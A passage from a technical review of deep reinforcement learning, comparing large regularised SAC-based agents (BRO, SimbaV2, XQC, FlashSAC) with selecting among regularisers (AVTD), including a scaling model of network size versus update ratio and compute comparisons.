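The best combination also failed to carry over to agents that learn from camera images. Nauman and colleagues added layer normalisation and resets to DrQ, an image-based agent, and trained it with one update per step. The average return fell from 173 to 89 on acrobot-swingup and rose from 75 to 167 on hopper-hop, though these figures are rough because they come from only three seeds.

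### One large, strongly regularised agent

Some of the same researchers then built a single fixed design, BRO, which they introduced in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024). BRO is a version of SAC with a critic of about 5 million weights. It combines layer normalisation, weight decay and full resets, and averages its two critics' estimates instead of taking the minimum. A second actor explores more optimistically. BRO makes ten updates per step, and a faster version makes two.

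BRO reached more than 80% of the best possible performance on 33 of 40 tasks from three benchmarks, while SAC with resets and 32 updates per step did so on 18. BRO's faster version took about as long to train as ordinary SAC and performed far better. The regularisation was essential, because an unregularised critic of similar size became unstable. On the tasks with a simulated dog, BRO's final return was 764 with its own critic network and 167 with a plain one.

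Several later designs follow the same approach but limit the size of the weights and of the signals inside the network in different ways. Three of them use a categorical critic, which predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns instead of a single value.

| Design | Normalisation inside the network | Control of the weights | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simba | Layer normalisation | Weight decay | Single value |
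| BRO | Layer normalisation | Weight decay and resets | Quantiles of the return |
| SimbaV2 | Signals scaled to length 1 | Scaled to length 1 after each update | Categorical |
| XQC | Batch normalisation | Scaled to length 1 after each update | Categorical |
| FlashSAC | Mainly batch normalisation | Scaled to length 1 after each update | Categorical |

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed SimbaV2 partly because regularisers are hard to tune. An agent learns too little if the penalty is too strong and overfits if it is too weak. SimbaV2 fixes the length of the weight vectors, which, unlike weight decay, has no coefficient to tune, and this removes part of the choice that a selector would make.

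Lee and colleagues used the same settings on 57 tasks from four benchmarks, with a million steps each. At one update per step, SimbaV2 had an average normalised score of 0.848. The version of Simba that used the most computation scored 0.818, BRO scored 0.807, and TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, scored 0.749. SimbaV2 also improved with more updates and larger networks, without resets.

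*XQC* (2025) explains why batch normalisation and fixed weight lengths work well together. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signals using their mean and variance over the batch, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change its output. Scaling the weights to length 1 is therefore harmless. It also keeps them from growing, which would gradually make each update smaller relative to the weights.

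FlashSAC applies these ideas at a larger scale. Across more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, Kim and colleagues report better final performance and faster training than PPO and strong off-policy agents. The gains were largest on tasks with many joints, such as manipulation with a robot hand, while on simpler robots FlashSAC performed about as well as PPO. The earlier combination had failed to carry over to camera images, but *V-Simba* (2026) adapts the Simba design for them and reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Its agent also trains faster than DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ.

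Researchers still have to select a fixed design, but they do it in advance. The BRO study trained more than 15,000 agents on tasks from the benchmarks it later used to report results. That much computation is acceptable if thousands of engineers then use the design, but the design may suit those benchmarks better than a new task. Researchers also disagree about components. Categorical critics caused many runs to fail when Nauman and colleagues tried them in an early version of BRO, but the three newest SAC designs in the table all use them.

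### Network size or more updates

If an engineer can afford five times the computation of one agent, training five agents is only one way to spend it. Fu and colleagues studied the choice between a larger critic and more updates per step. They measure computation as

UTD × network size × environment steps

and model the number of environment steps needed to reach a given return as

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

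where σ is the UTD, N is the network size, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. More updates shrink only the second term and a larger network shrinks only the third, so it usually pays to increase both.

For example, suppose that D_min is 100,000, both exponents are 1, and the other two terms each start at 100,000. The agent then needs 300,000 steps. Quadrupling either σ or N reduces this to 225,000. Doubling both takes the same computation per step as quadrupling one, but reduces the total to 200,000 steps. Training five agents changes neither σ nor N, so in this model, selection helps only if the chosen regulariser improves the constants.

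Fu and colleagues tested their fitted rule at equal computation. Increasing only the UTD required 26% more data on average than the recommended split, and increasing only the network size required 11% more. The best split varied by task, although many splits did almost equally well. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and a modest increase in UTD.

Enlarging the network also tends to take less time than adding updates, because an accelerator can do most of the extra work in parallel, whereas each update has to wait for the previous one. In the BRO study, a critic of 26 million weights with one update per step performed significantly better than a small critic with 15 updates, in a third of the time. The benefit of size levelled off at about 5 million weights.

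More updates can still be worthwhile when data are hard to collect, as they may be on a robot. Rybkin and colleagues found that raising the UTD ratio predictably reduced the data needed to reach a target return but increased total computation.

AVTD uses a similar amount of computation to a large fixed agent, by Fu and colleagues' measure. On HalfCheetah, the two critics in each of Li and colleagues' agents have about 144,000 weights in total. Five agents at a UTD of 20 therefore make 5 × 144,000 × 20, or about 14 million, weight updates per environment step. The faster version of BRO makes 5 million × 2, or 10 million, and standard BRO makes 50 million. These figures ignore the actors and the batch sizes. Even if all five agents train in parallel, AVTD needs 20 consecutive updates per step, while the faster BRO needs two.

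### Comparisons at equal computation

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, AVTD made about five times as many updates as each agent with a single regulariser, so the result shows how well AVTD uses data but not how well it uses computation. Computation was equal only when they compared AVTD with choosing among the same agents at random, by training TD error or by Q-gap. AVTD did better overall in each comparison, which supports its selection rule but doesn't show that five agents are better than one large one.

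The evidence for D3RB is better in this respect, because D3RB makes the same total number of updates over a run as a single agent. In *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, it still performed about as well as the best Atari architecture trained alone. ORSO also outperformed its baseline at an equal budget. These experiments support selection when some candidates are poor and nobody knows which, but they did not involve regularisers.

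However, the fixed designs perform well on dozens of tasks with the same settings, and they combine regularisers that a selector would choose between. Several of AVTD's candidates, such as weight decay alone, would now be weak baselines. An engineer with a standard control task in simulation has little reason to train five small agents before trying one of the fixed designs.

Selection is most attractive for an unusual task on a real robot, where a fixed design might fail and repeating the run would take days. Even BRO fell short of 80% on seven of its 40 tasks. It did not solve acrobot-swingup within a million steps, and AVTD had settled on an inferior regulariser for the same task. A selector could choose among several strong designs instead of the weaker candidates from 2023, but five copies of a 5-million-weight agent would use far more of the accelerator than AVTD's original agents did.

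Neither the BRO study nor the SimbaV2 study includes AVTD as a baseline. A fair test would give AVTD and a single large agent the same data and the same computation per step, on tasks not used to design either. It would also need to include training time, because an accelerator can sometimes run far more of one method's computation in parallel than another's, even when the total computation is the same.
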